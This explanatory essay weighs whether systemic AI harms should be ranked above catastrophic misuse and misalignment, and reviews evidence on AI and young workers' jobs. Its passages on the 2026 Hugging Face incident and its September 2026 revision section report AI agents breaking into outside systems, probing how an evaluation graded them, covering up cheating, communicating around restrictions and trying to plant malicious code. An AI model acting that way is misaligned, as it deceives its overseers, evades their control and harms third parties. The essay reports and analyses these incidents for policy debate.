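# Ranking Systemic AI Harms above Catastrophic Misuse and Misalignment

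## What is being ranked and what priority means

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) should come first. Some worry most about a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or someone using one to help build a weapon. Others think slower damage deserves more concern, such as rising inequality, lost trust, or a handful of companies' hold over the technology. The disagreement is years old, but it became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that those who build the technology sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Two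 weeks later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, gave similar warnings to the United Nations Security Council (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Critics replied that everyday harms were going unnoticed. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, held that AI already does damage and that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse.

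The two camps' lists of dangers partly overlap. Altman named two ways in which AI could go very badly, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*: people could lose control of it, or a small group could use it to gather power. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, but TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that the worry leaves no room for concerns about jobs and schools. Much of the disagreement is therefore about order, so it matters exactly what is being ranked.

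### Causes and sizes

Systemic harm, misuse and misalignment are names for causes. *Systemic harm* is large-scale social damage that many uses of AI produce together, without the failure of any one system. Suppose that ten thousand companies each hand part of their junior work to AI. Each decision may be lawful and even sensible, and every model may work as its makers intended, yet a year's school-leavers find no first job. Grey and Segerie (2025), two researchers at the French Center for AI Safety, add in their survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* that responsibility for such harm is spread over so many actors that the usual ways of holding someone to account are poorly suited to it.

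*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. An everyday example is a fraudster who has a chatbot write thousands of personal-looking emails to steal passwords. People who warn of catastrophe have in mind a terrorist who gets help from AI with a pathogen.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define it in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A recent candidate is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says the agents violated instructions and covered up their cheating. But the label is open to dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues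 that the systems in such episodes stay under their handlers' control, and that the handlers encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching, which would make the trouble closer to negligence than to disobedience.

Catastrophe and extinction describe the size of a harm. A *catastrophe* is a sudden event with mass casualties or a comparable loss, such as an engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions. But writers set the threshold very differently. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when roughly 10% of the world's population is affected, now some 800 million people, and recovery remains possible. "Affected" seems to include more than deaths, because one of their own examples, the 1918 influenza, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more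 than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Two people arguing about whether an AI catastrophe is likely may therefore be picturing events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

*Extinction* means that everyone dies. "Existential risk" is a wider term, under which Grey and Segerie include any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Every extinction is a catastrophe, but few catastrophes are extinctions, so catastrophe is at least as likely as extinction and could be far more likely. A critic who refutes Hubinger's 10% has therefore not yet shown that catastrophes are unlikely. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal are sceptical of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, but they still expect that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI tools.

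"Systemic" describes a harm's cause and "catastrophic" describes its size, so a harm can be both. Grey and Segerie, for example, count mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies as a possible catastrophe, although its cause is systemic. Strictly, then, ranking "systemic" above "catastrophic" compares a cause with a size. People actually argue over a narrower claim, which compares systemic harms that fall short of catastrophe with misuse and misalignment that reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor place systemic harms below catastrophe.

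Systemic harms and present harms are different categories, though critics often conflate them. The Nation's main example of a present harm is Lavender, a tool the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, as the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024. If the report is right, that harm is present and grave, but it is not systemic, because it came from people using a system as they intended. Mass unemployment from AI would be systemic, but it has not happened. People who put present harms first will often agree with people who put systemic harms first, but for different reasons, and they will disagree about cases like these.

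### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The phrase "systemic risk" is confusing because lawyers and economists used it before critics of AI did. In Grey and Segerie's survey, it means social damage that emerges as AI spreads through economies and politics.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" differently. There it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry such risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The classification depends on the model and its capabilities, and the EU's accompanying code of practice lists biological weapons and loss of control among the risks. A European official who ranks "systemic risk" first may therefore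 be prioritizing dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor want ranked lower.

In finance, where the phrase is older, "systemic risk" means the danger that the failure of one bank or market will spread through the links between institutions and damage the whole economy, as happened after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. This spread, called contagion, is essential to the financial sense. Inequality could rise enormously without any contagion, and would then be a systemic harm in the social sense but not a systemic risk in the financial sense.

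### Four things a ranking can order

"Harm A has priority over harm B" can mean that A is worse, that A is more likely, that A deserves more attention, or that the next dollar or law should address A. People switch between these meanings without noticing. LeCun's "biggest danger" could be the worst one, the most likely one, or some combination of the two.

An example with invented numbers shows how the orders can differ. Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 20 million people and an 80% chance of a wave of job losses among office workers. Comparing the two requires a common unit, so suppose also that the poverty, illness and despair from the job losses would be as bad as 300,000 deaths. How many ruined careers are as bad as one death is a question of values that data can't settle.

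| Invented figures, in deaths or their equivalent | Engineered pandemic | Wave of job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | 20,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance within ten years | 1% | 80% |
| Expected harm | 200,000 | 240,000 |
| Expected harm that the next $100 million removes | 20,000 | 4,800 |

The third row uses *expected value*, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the pandemic that is 0.01 × 20,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 200,000. For the job losses it is 0.8 × 300,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 240,000. In this example the pandemic kills either 20 million people or none, never 200,000. That figure is an average over many imagined decades, which is one reason some people distrust expected value for events that happen at most once.

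The pandemic would be much worse than the job losses, but the job losses are much more likely, and their expected harm is slightly greater. Deciding where to spend also requires knowing what the next $100 million would change. Suppose it would buy enough vaccine capacity and laboratory screening to lower the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 0.9%. That would prevent 0.001 × 20,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths. Spending the same money on retraining might remove 2% of the expected harm from the job losses, or 0.02 × 240,000 = 4,800. The pandemic is then the higher priority, although its expected harm is smaller.

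This result depends on how much the money reduces the risk. If governments have already paid for the cheap defences, and another $100 million only lowers the chance from 1% to 0.99%, the money prevents 2,000 expected deaths and the job losses rank first again. The two rank equally when the money lowers the chance by 0.024 percentage points, because 0.00024 × 20,000,000 = 4,800.

In general, write *p* for the probability of a harm and *L* for its size, so that the expected harm is *pL*. A measure that lowers the probability by Δ*p* and the size by Δ*L* removes about

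Δ*p* × *L* + *p* × Δ*L*.

The size of a problem doesn't determine how much good the next dollar spent on it would do. Spending on a vast problem that nobody knows how to reduce can achieve less than spending on a modest one with a cheap remedy. *Tractability* usually means how much of a problem extra effort would remove. The *threshold probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which prioritizing spending on systemic harms stops being the better choice, with tractability and the sizes of the harms held fixed.

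Hazards can rank differently for attention than for funding or legislation. One may need a great deal of study but hardly any money, if the main difficulty is that nobody knows whether it is real. Another may need one well-understood law and little further discussion. Mollick's complaint is about attention. He says that if public alarm settles on "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else, but he offers no measurement to support this empirical claim. The Nation cites the data scientist David Shor's figure that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The figure gives an idea of how widespread the fear is, but not of whether it has reduced concern about jobs.

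Laws compete with each other less directly than spending does, because a parliament can pass two bills in one session and one bill can serve two purposes, whereas a government cannot spend the same dollar twice. Still, legislators have limited time and patience. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, raises this concern in a passage quoted by a Prospect contributor, writing that rules for a "future fantasy" lead people to neglect "governing the technology in front of us".

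### Four possible grounds

The sense of priority that matters most for policy is where the next unit of money or law should go. Someone might put systemic harms first in this sense on four possible grounds, which writers on the subject rarely distinguish.

The most obvious argument for ranking catastrophe lower is that it is so unlikely that it counts for less, despite its scale. Marcus tells his readers that they need not worry about the end of the species by 2030. Hubinger's figure weighs against this view, as does the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view in one survey of AI researchers was "something like" 10%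 if development continues. These figures are not directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers ten years, while Scher's assumes continued development and has no date.

Another argument for putting systemic harms first is that they may be more tractable. Governments may know how to soften job losses but not how to prevent a takeover by machines. Mollick says that people "get to make choices" about how the technology works, and that policy could encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. Probability still matters, however, because the formula above includes both factors, and a high enough *p* can make even a clumsy measure against catastrophe worthwhile. The exception is the extreme case where no available measure would reduce the danger at all, since money for prevention is then wasted whether the chance is one in a million or one in two.

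Another ground for the ranking is standards of evidence. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test, the Los Angeles Times commentator reports. This is a reason not to base policy on such forecasts, and one could accept it without believing that extinction is unlikely. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

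People who agree on every fact may still disagree about values, such as how much extra weight the poorest should get, or whether the loss of all future generations counts for more than the deaths of those now alive. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers want to prioritize preventing improbable disasters, alongside work on current harms, because humanity cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive. Others would give this irreversibility less weight relative to suffering they can already see.

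Suspicion about motives often accompanies these arguments. Timnit Gebru, a researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, says in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that companies are really engaged in "regulatory capture", bending the rules that should restrain them. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Donald Trump with very different politics, has made the same charge against Anthropic. The charge may be a good reason to discount what a company says about its own product. But a warning can be both profitable and true, so the charge affects how much to trust certain estimates but is not a separate reason to rank inequality above pandemics.

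Arguments for ranking systemic harms first seem to differ in which of the four grounds they mainly rely on. The contributor to Prospect maintains that the real counter-argument to the warnings is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Narayanan and Kapoor make their ranking conditional on AI being a "normal" technology, one that spreads slowly and stays under human control, which looks much more like a claim about what is likely. A ranking that relies on probability needs a figure, or at least an upper limit, while one that relies on evidence or values needs an argument that the order would hold even if Hinton's 10% turned out to be right.

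## Why the normal-technology view puts systemic harms first

Narayanan, a Princeton professor, and Kapoor published the best-known version of this ranking in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe their earlier newsletter and book, *AI Snake Oil*, as calling out dubious and harmful uses of AI "here and now". The 2025 essay is about a future in which AI is far more capable than it is today.

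The normal-technology view treats AI as comparable to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that AI would transform cognitive work as earlier machines transformed mechanical work. Its proponents reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, that would upend the world within a year or two. Narayanan called threats to humanity's existence "valid things to worry about" and was glad that people were researching them. But he thinks so many obstacles lie between a more capable model and any large effect, good or bad, that such effects will take decades.

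### The list and the condition

The essay covers accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and what Narayanan and Kapoor call "non-catastrophic but systemic risks". Of the eleven risks in this last group, three concern work and money: massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and rising inequality. Four concern public life: the erosion of trust, a polluted information supply, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. The other four are entrenched discrimination, concentrated power, mass surveillance and help for authoritarian governments.

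The harms grouped as systemic are less alike than the shared label suggests. Mass surveillance, for example, looks a lot like misuse, because a government that watches all its citizens with AI does so deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor class it as systemic because the damage goes beyond the immediate effects of any particular AI system.

"If AI is normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor write, systemic risks "become far more important" than catastrophic ones. Someone who expects AI to escape human control soon can accept this ranking, because it applies only if that expectation is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the ranking doesn't cover the case in which AI is not normal technology, and they warn that policies suited to one case may make the other worse.

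The ranking therefore depends heavily on what "normal technology" means. *AI as Normal Technology* presents its thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) called the thesis a very weak claim, almost a tautology to many readers, that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. A claim that weak implies very little, and it certainly doesn't imply that inequality matters far more than an engineered pandemic. If the ranking has good support, it must come from the more specific claims that surround the thesis.

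### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as stating a worldview, not defending a proposition, so any list of premises is a reconstruction. This one seems faithful:

1. AI amplifies instabilities that society already has, because people and organisations use it to advance their own interests.
2. People and organisations will remain in control of AI, even when it is much more capable.
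3. The main defences against misuse belong outside the AI model.
4. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative.
5. Earlier transformative technologies, chiefly those of the Industrial Revolution, caused large social disruption.
6. Therefore, if AI is normal technology, systemic harms are far more important than catastrophic ones.

The claim about amplification explains where systemic harms come from. A warehouse firm that already drives its staff hard can use AI to time their every movement, even if the AI works as intended. But amplification alone is no reason to rank systemic harms first, because AI might amplify terrorism too. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that bioterrorism is an "AI risk" any more than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available online and existing defences would also work against AI-assisted attackers. The same reasoning seems to apply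 to inequality, which is older than AI and which governments already address through taxes and labour law. If AI's role as an amplifier is a reason to care more about inequality, it's hard to see why it should be a reason to stop treating bioterrorism as an AI problem. The two cases could differ in whether existing defences will hold, but that depends on the other premises.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue most fully for the premise about control. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute the step from capability to power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. On their account, people who fear superintelligence expect capable systems to gain power and so try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop the systems from gaining dangerous power. They also doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people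 working with AI. In particular, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they admit that control is more tractable if this prediction holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will keep control of AI mostly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, with regulation filling the gaps. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, did well. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes. That may be right, but the evidence comes from a handful of firms in an industry where crashes happen on public roads and regulators can take away a licence. It's weak evidence about an AI laboratory's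 internal tests, which outsiders rarely see. They also left military AI out of their analysis of arms races, saying that it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics. Commercial incentives to be careful may count for much less there.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the premise about misuse with phishing. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender works in marketing or wants to steal passwords, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's program, which combines many innocent-looking steps. Training the model to refuse therefore either obstructs honest users or fails to stop determined criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses against biological weapons on the points where someone has to buy materials or pass a screening check.

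This is a good argument about where defences belong, but the ranking also depends on those defences being strong enough, which the argument doesn't show. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics. They were more hopeful about computer security. In 2025 they judged that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders over attackers, and they opposed restricting such tools only as long as this holds.

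Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero. They think so because organisations extend trust in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. The hard case for this argument is a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem, partly because AI also helps people detect deception and partly because developers can examine a system's internals. That reply is reasonable if AI stays at a level where people can check it. But the premise about control was supposed to establish that it will,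 so the claim about misalignment isn't really independent support.

The last argument for putting systemic harms first is historical. The Industrial Revolution crowded people into cities, where they met harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and it helped give rise to both industrial capitalism and the socialist reaction against it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the view's proponents for jumping from the claim that AI's impacts will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. They would probably reply that they never inferred one from the other. They say they assume past patterns will apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise, so continuity is a starting point that evidence could overturn. The criticism still has some force. The Industrial Revolution is decent evidence that systemic harms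 will come, but steam engines could not escape their owners' control, so the precedent tells us almost nothing about how likely a loss of control over AI is, which the ranking also depends on.

### The missing step

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Someone could agree that AI will magnify inequality, that people will mostly keep control, that defences against misuse belong outside the model, that misalignment is speculative and that industrialisation was brutal, and still think that a small remaining risk of a man-made pandemic deserves more concern than all eleven systemic harms together.

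A further premise would close the gap in the argument, roughly that existing institutions will contain catastrophic dangers much better than systemic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state it in those words, but their comparison of transport with social media gives it good support. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product failure, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. When a feed algorithm contributes to some social ill, attribution is extremely hard and even the research remains contested, so neither the market nor the regulator corrects the problem. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to recognize what social media was doing. If AI's accidents are like car crashes while its effects on trust and inequality are like those of social media, then systemic harms are the ones that will go uncorrected.

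The best reason offered for the ranking seems to be the factual claim that societies respond quickly to visible harms with an obvious culprit. This is less reassuring for dangers that aren't preceded by smaller harms. People can learn from a first car crash that kills a few, but the first successful use of AI to make a pathogen could kill millions.

Slow diffusion, the other well-known part of the normal-technology view, doesn't obviously support the ranking, because it is a reason to worry less about job losses, one of the main systemic harms. If AI takes decades to change the economy, workers and governments have longer to adapt, and the losses should hurt less. Kapoor and Narayanan say in their guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*,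 a May 2026 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about the labour market but is far more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological risks, which he thinks justify extraordinary government action. Thompson can therefore accept the economic half of the normal-technology view without putting systemic harms first. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they made a different argument about misuse, which rests on the balance between attackers and defenders, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

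### Predictions and values

Nearly all the premises are factual claims. The claim that people will keep control is a prediction, as is the unstated claim that institutions will handle accidents better than inequality. The claims about amplification and the Industrial Revolution are causal and historical, and they become predictions when applied to AI. The claim about where defences against misuse belong is partly about engineering and partly a recommendation. Calling misalignment speculative is a judgement about the evidence.

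The ranking depends on values mainly through the word "important". Ranking a weakened press against a million deaths requires a common unit, as comparing the pandemic with the job losses did, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't give one. They note that some people would assign extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all possible future lives, and that calculations with infinities tend to end in absurdity. But they don't argue that these people are wrong to value the future this way, so someone with those values could accept every factual premise and still reject the conclusion. On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor say they want measures that people with widely different values could accept, and they oppose restrictions on freedom that rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject. That view about what governments may legitimately do wouldn't by itself put inequality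 above pandemics.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", since human choices could still lead to radically different futures. Their view therefore ranks catastrophic risks lower partly on the assumption that people will do what is needed to control AI. Even if this ranking is right, it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for spending less on controlling AI. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient that a blood condition is a lesser worry than a bad knee, provided the patient keeps taking the pills, but that would not be a reason to spend less on the pills.

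Narayanan and Kapoor also claim less than some readers suppose, because they describe what they see as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it or to the alternatives. The median is the middle case, with half of the possible outcomes better and half worse. In an invented example with ten equally likely futures, AI spreads much as electricity did and increases inequality in the best eight, and it causes a catastrophe in the worst two. The median future has no catastrophe, but the chance of one is 20%, which is more than Hubinger's "above 10%" strictly requires. A correct description of the median outcome is therefore compatible with a very high risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor need their other premises to rule out such a risk.

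Narayanan and Kapoor relate their proposed shift of focus to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea that many smaller AI harms could accumulate into an existential threat. But they think the systemic risks on their list, such as inequality and lost trust, are "unlikely to be existential", though extremely serious. This makes their ranking harder to defend than Kasirzadeh's position would be, because it places harms that they expect humanity to survive above some that it might not.

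### The September 2026 revision

Seventeen months after the original essay, incidents involving AI agents had given Kapoor and Narayanan reason to check it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. It also mentions agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. Many people who work on AI safety saw an alignment crisis, while security practitioners mostly saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the incidents as primarily a security problem, but they say that security for AI agents is not yet solved.

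They list three mistakes of their own. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, rather than when many people use them. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

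Each of these affects the argument for ranking systemic harms first. The guide had described the core of the thesis as the claim that AI's risks are realised when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but the Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test. The paperclip example has the same weakness, because it treats tests as places where a system can fail harmlessly. The prediction that people would keep control relied heavily on companies' own incentives to take precautions, which weren't enough in this case. Jaggedness matters for misuse because defenders who plan for steady progress may find that attackers' tools have improved much faster in one field than in the rest.

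Their tone has also changed in a way their list doesn't mention. In 2025 they wrote in the guide that controlling AI without solving alignment didn't "even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. In 2026 they say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough, including in research. They are now "cautiously optimistic", and they still expect extra money for control to achieve more than extra money for alignment.

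Proponents of the normal-technology view think their *continuity hypothesis* held up. This is roughly the idea that dangerous behaviour will appear in small, noticeable ways before it can do great harm. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. This is evidence for the hypothesis, and it fits the car-crash comparison well, since there was a victim and a culprit, and people were angry within weeks. But the known incidents are the ones in which agents failed to hide, so they can't show how often agents succeed. A warning also helps only if the companies change what they do afterwards, which a fierce reaction doesn't guarantee.

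They also now call cyberoffence, the use of AI to attack computer systems, an urgent risk, because it has unusual properties that let agents carry it out autonomously. They think it plausible, though not certain, that more capable agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they see enough evidence to act now. Their 2025 argument against restricting such capabilities depended on that balance staying roughly the same.

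The ranking isn't among the things they say they got wrong, and a bad summer for OpenAI can't refute it, because it is a claim about what would matter if AI were normal. The evidence for amplification and the lessons of the Industrial Revolution haven't changed either. But it is now less safe to assume that AI is normal. Their guide predicted that if they turned out to be wrong, they would more likely be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong, yet the 2026 essay corrects several parts of the view and keeps the overall framework. The view may be more adjustable than they thought, or the corrections may be early signs of a larger error. One summer of incidents isn't enough to tell.

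The ranking has weakened more as practical advice. Calling cyberoffence urgent doesn't strictly contradict it, since a risk can need action sooner without being more important overall. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the best approach to AI safety is to identify and address particular risks, and they name biological risks and military AI as other areas for investment. Someone who follows that advice might compare defending hospitals against automated attacks with retraining clerks, and may well decide to defend the hospitals first. The general claim that systemic harms are "far more important" is little help with that choice, which depends on what the next dollar spent on each would prevent.

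## The evidence on inequality, trust and concentrated power

Choosing between the hospitals and the clerks requires some idea of how much AI is harming the clerks. The evidence on inequality, trust and concentrated power only partly supports a claim often made by people who want less talk of catastrophe, that systemic harms are already here while extinction is only a forecast.

### Inequality and work

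AI could widen inequality in several steps. A company gives a chatbot the drafting and checking that new staff used to do, and so hires fewer beginners. The people it turns away lose wages now and the experience that would have raised their wages later. The company keeps part of the savings, and its owners are mostly rich already. Any of these steps might not happen. For example, cheaper work might bring in so much new business that the company hires more people than before.

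The best-known evidence concerns the hiring of beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

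The 19% is a gap between groups of young workers, so it doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by about 2%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

Some details do point towards AI. Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them, which fits the idea that chatbots take over tasks beginners would have done. The decline is also sharpest where people use AI to do a task outright. With Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each extra standard deviation of automation in an occupation. They found no such decline where people use AI mainly as a helper.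 The overall gap also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so higher rates look like a poor explanation.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report results that weaken the case. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap halved to 9 points when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. It was 8 points when they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, and a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance. They argue that controlling for education may remove part of a real effect, because AI is best at the kind of codified knowledge that degrees teach. That is plausible, but it means we can't use the data to distinguish an effect of AI from some other shock to graduate work.

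Exposed occupations had also gained about 13 points relative to the others during the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so some of the fall is a return to normal. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the national American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole divergence.

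The main rival explanation is remote work. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers find it harder to supervise them at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, each predicted that the junior share of new hires would fall by about 5 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. When they analysed the two together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared. The remote-work effect amounts to about one in every 20 new hires shifting from a junior to a senior person among financial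 analysts, compared with construction carpenters, who can hardly work from home.

The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay on these results, the junior share of hires in the four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that in their data AI exposure still predicts a falling junior share after they allow for remote work, even when they copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online career profiles and job advertisements. The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work paper measured both remote work and AI use too indirectly to persuade him. He also said that employers use AI as an excuse for not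 hiring.

Neither explanation has been established. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so few occupations can be used to test one explanation against the other. The answer matters for ranking harms because, if remote work is the main cause, the hiring gap is mostly not an AI harm. Lambert and Schindler see the remote-work explanation as grounds for optimism, because firms can learn to train beginners at a distance, whereas a gap caused by AI would call for more drastic remedies.

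Research on graduates and on workers outside America has mostly found little effect from AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work helped explain rising unemployment among young graduates, while AI did not, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were in jobs below their qualifications, according to the New York Fed's figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But the European Central Bank, quoted in the same paper, concluded that there isn't yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to either AI or remote work.

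The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not driving the rise in youth unemployment, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more exposed to AI. The payroll data weaken this inference, because the most exposed jobs also lost ground among occupations that employ few graduates, such as clerical ones.

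In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in 11 highly exposed Danish occupations to official records of pay and hours. Most employers had adopted chatbots and workers reported benefits, yet two years after ChatGPT's release the researchers could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. This is a more direct test than comparing occupations by exposure, because they knew who used the tools. But the study can't show what has happened since, and the American gap has continued to widen.

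None of this yet concerns inequality between rich and poor. A shortage of beginners' jobs in the exposed occupations might even narrow pay gaps for a while, because those occupations pay better than average. AI can also help the weakest workers in a job most. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes research on more than 5,000 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by 15% with an AI assistant and by about 30% among the less experienced and less skilled. It also cites a randomised experiment in which access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

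Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay, and the evidence on pay conflicts. Azar and colleagues, as summarised by Lambert and Schindler, found that starting wages for junior posts fell by 6.3% in firms exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay, although their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Unequal use of AI could also widen inequality. According to Census figures in Bailey's *Who Benefits From AI* (2026), 77% of American adults in households earning at least $150,000 had recently used AI, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000.

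Leigh expects the larger inequality to come from ownership. In a November 2026 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that workers' share of American national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8%. The wealthiest tenth of households owned nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half owned 2%, according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. If income moves from wages to profits, it is therefore fairly certain that the wealthiest households would gain the most.

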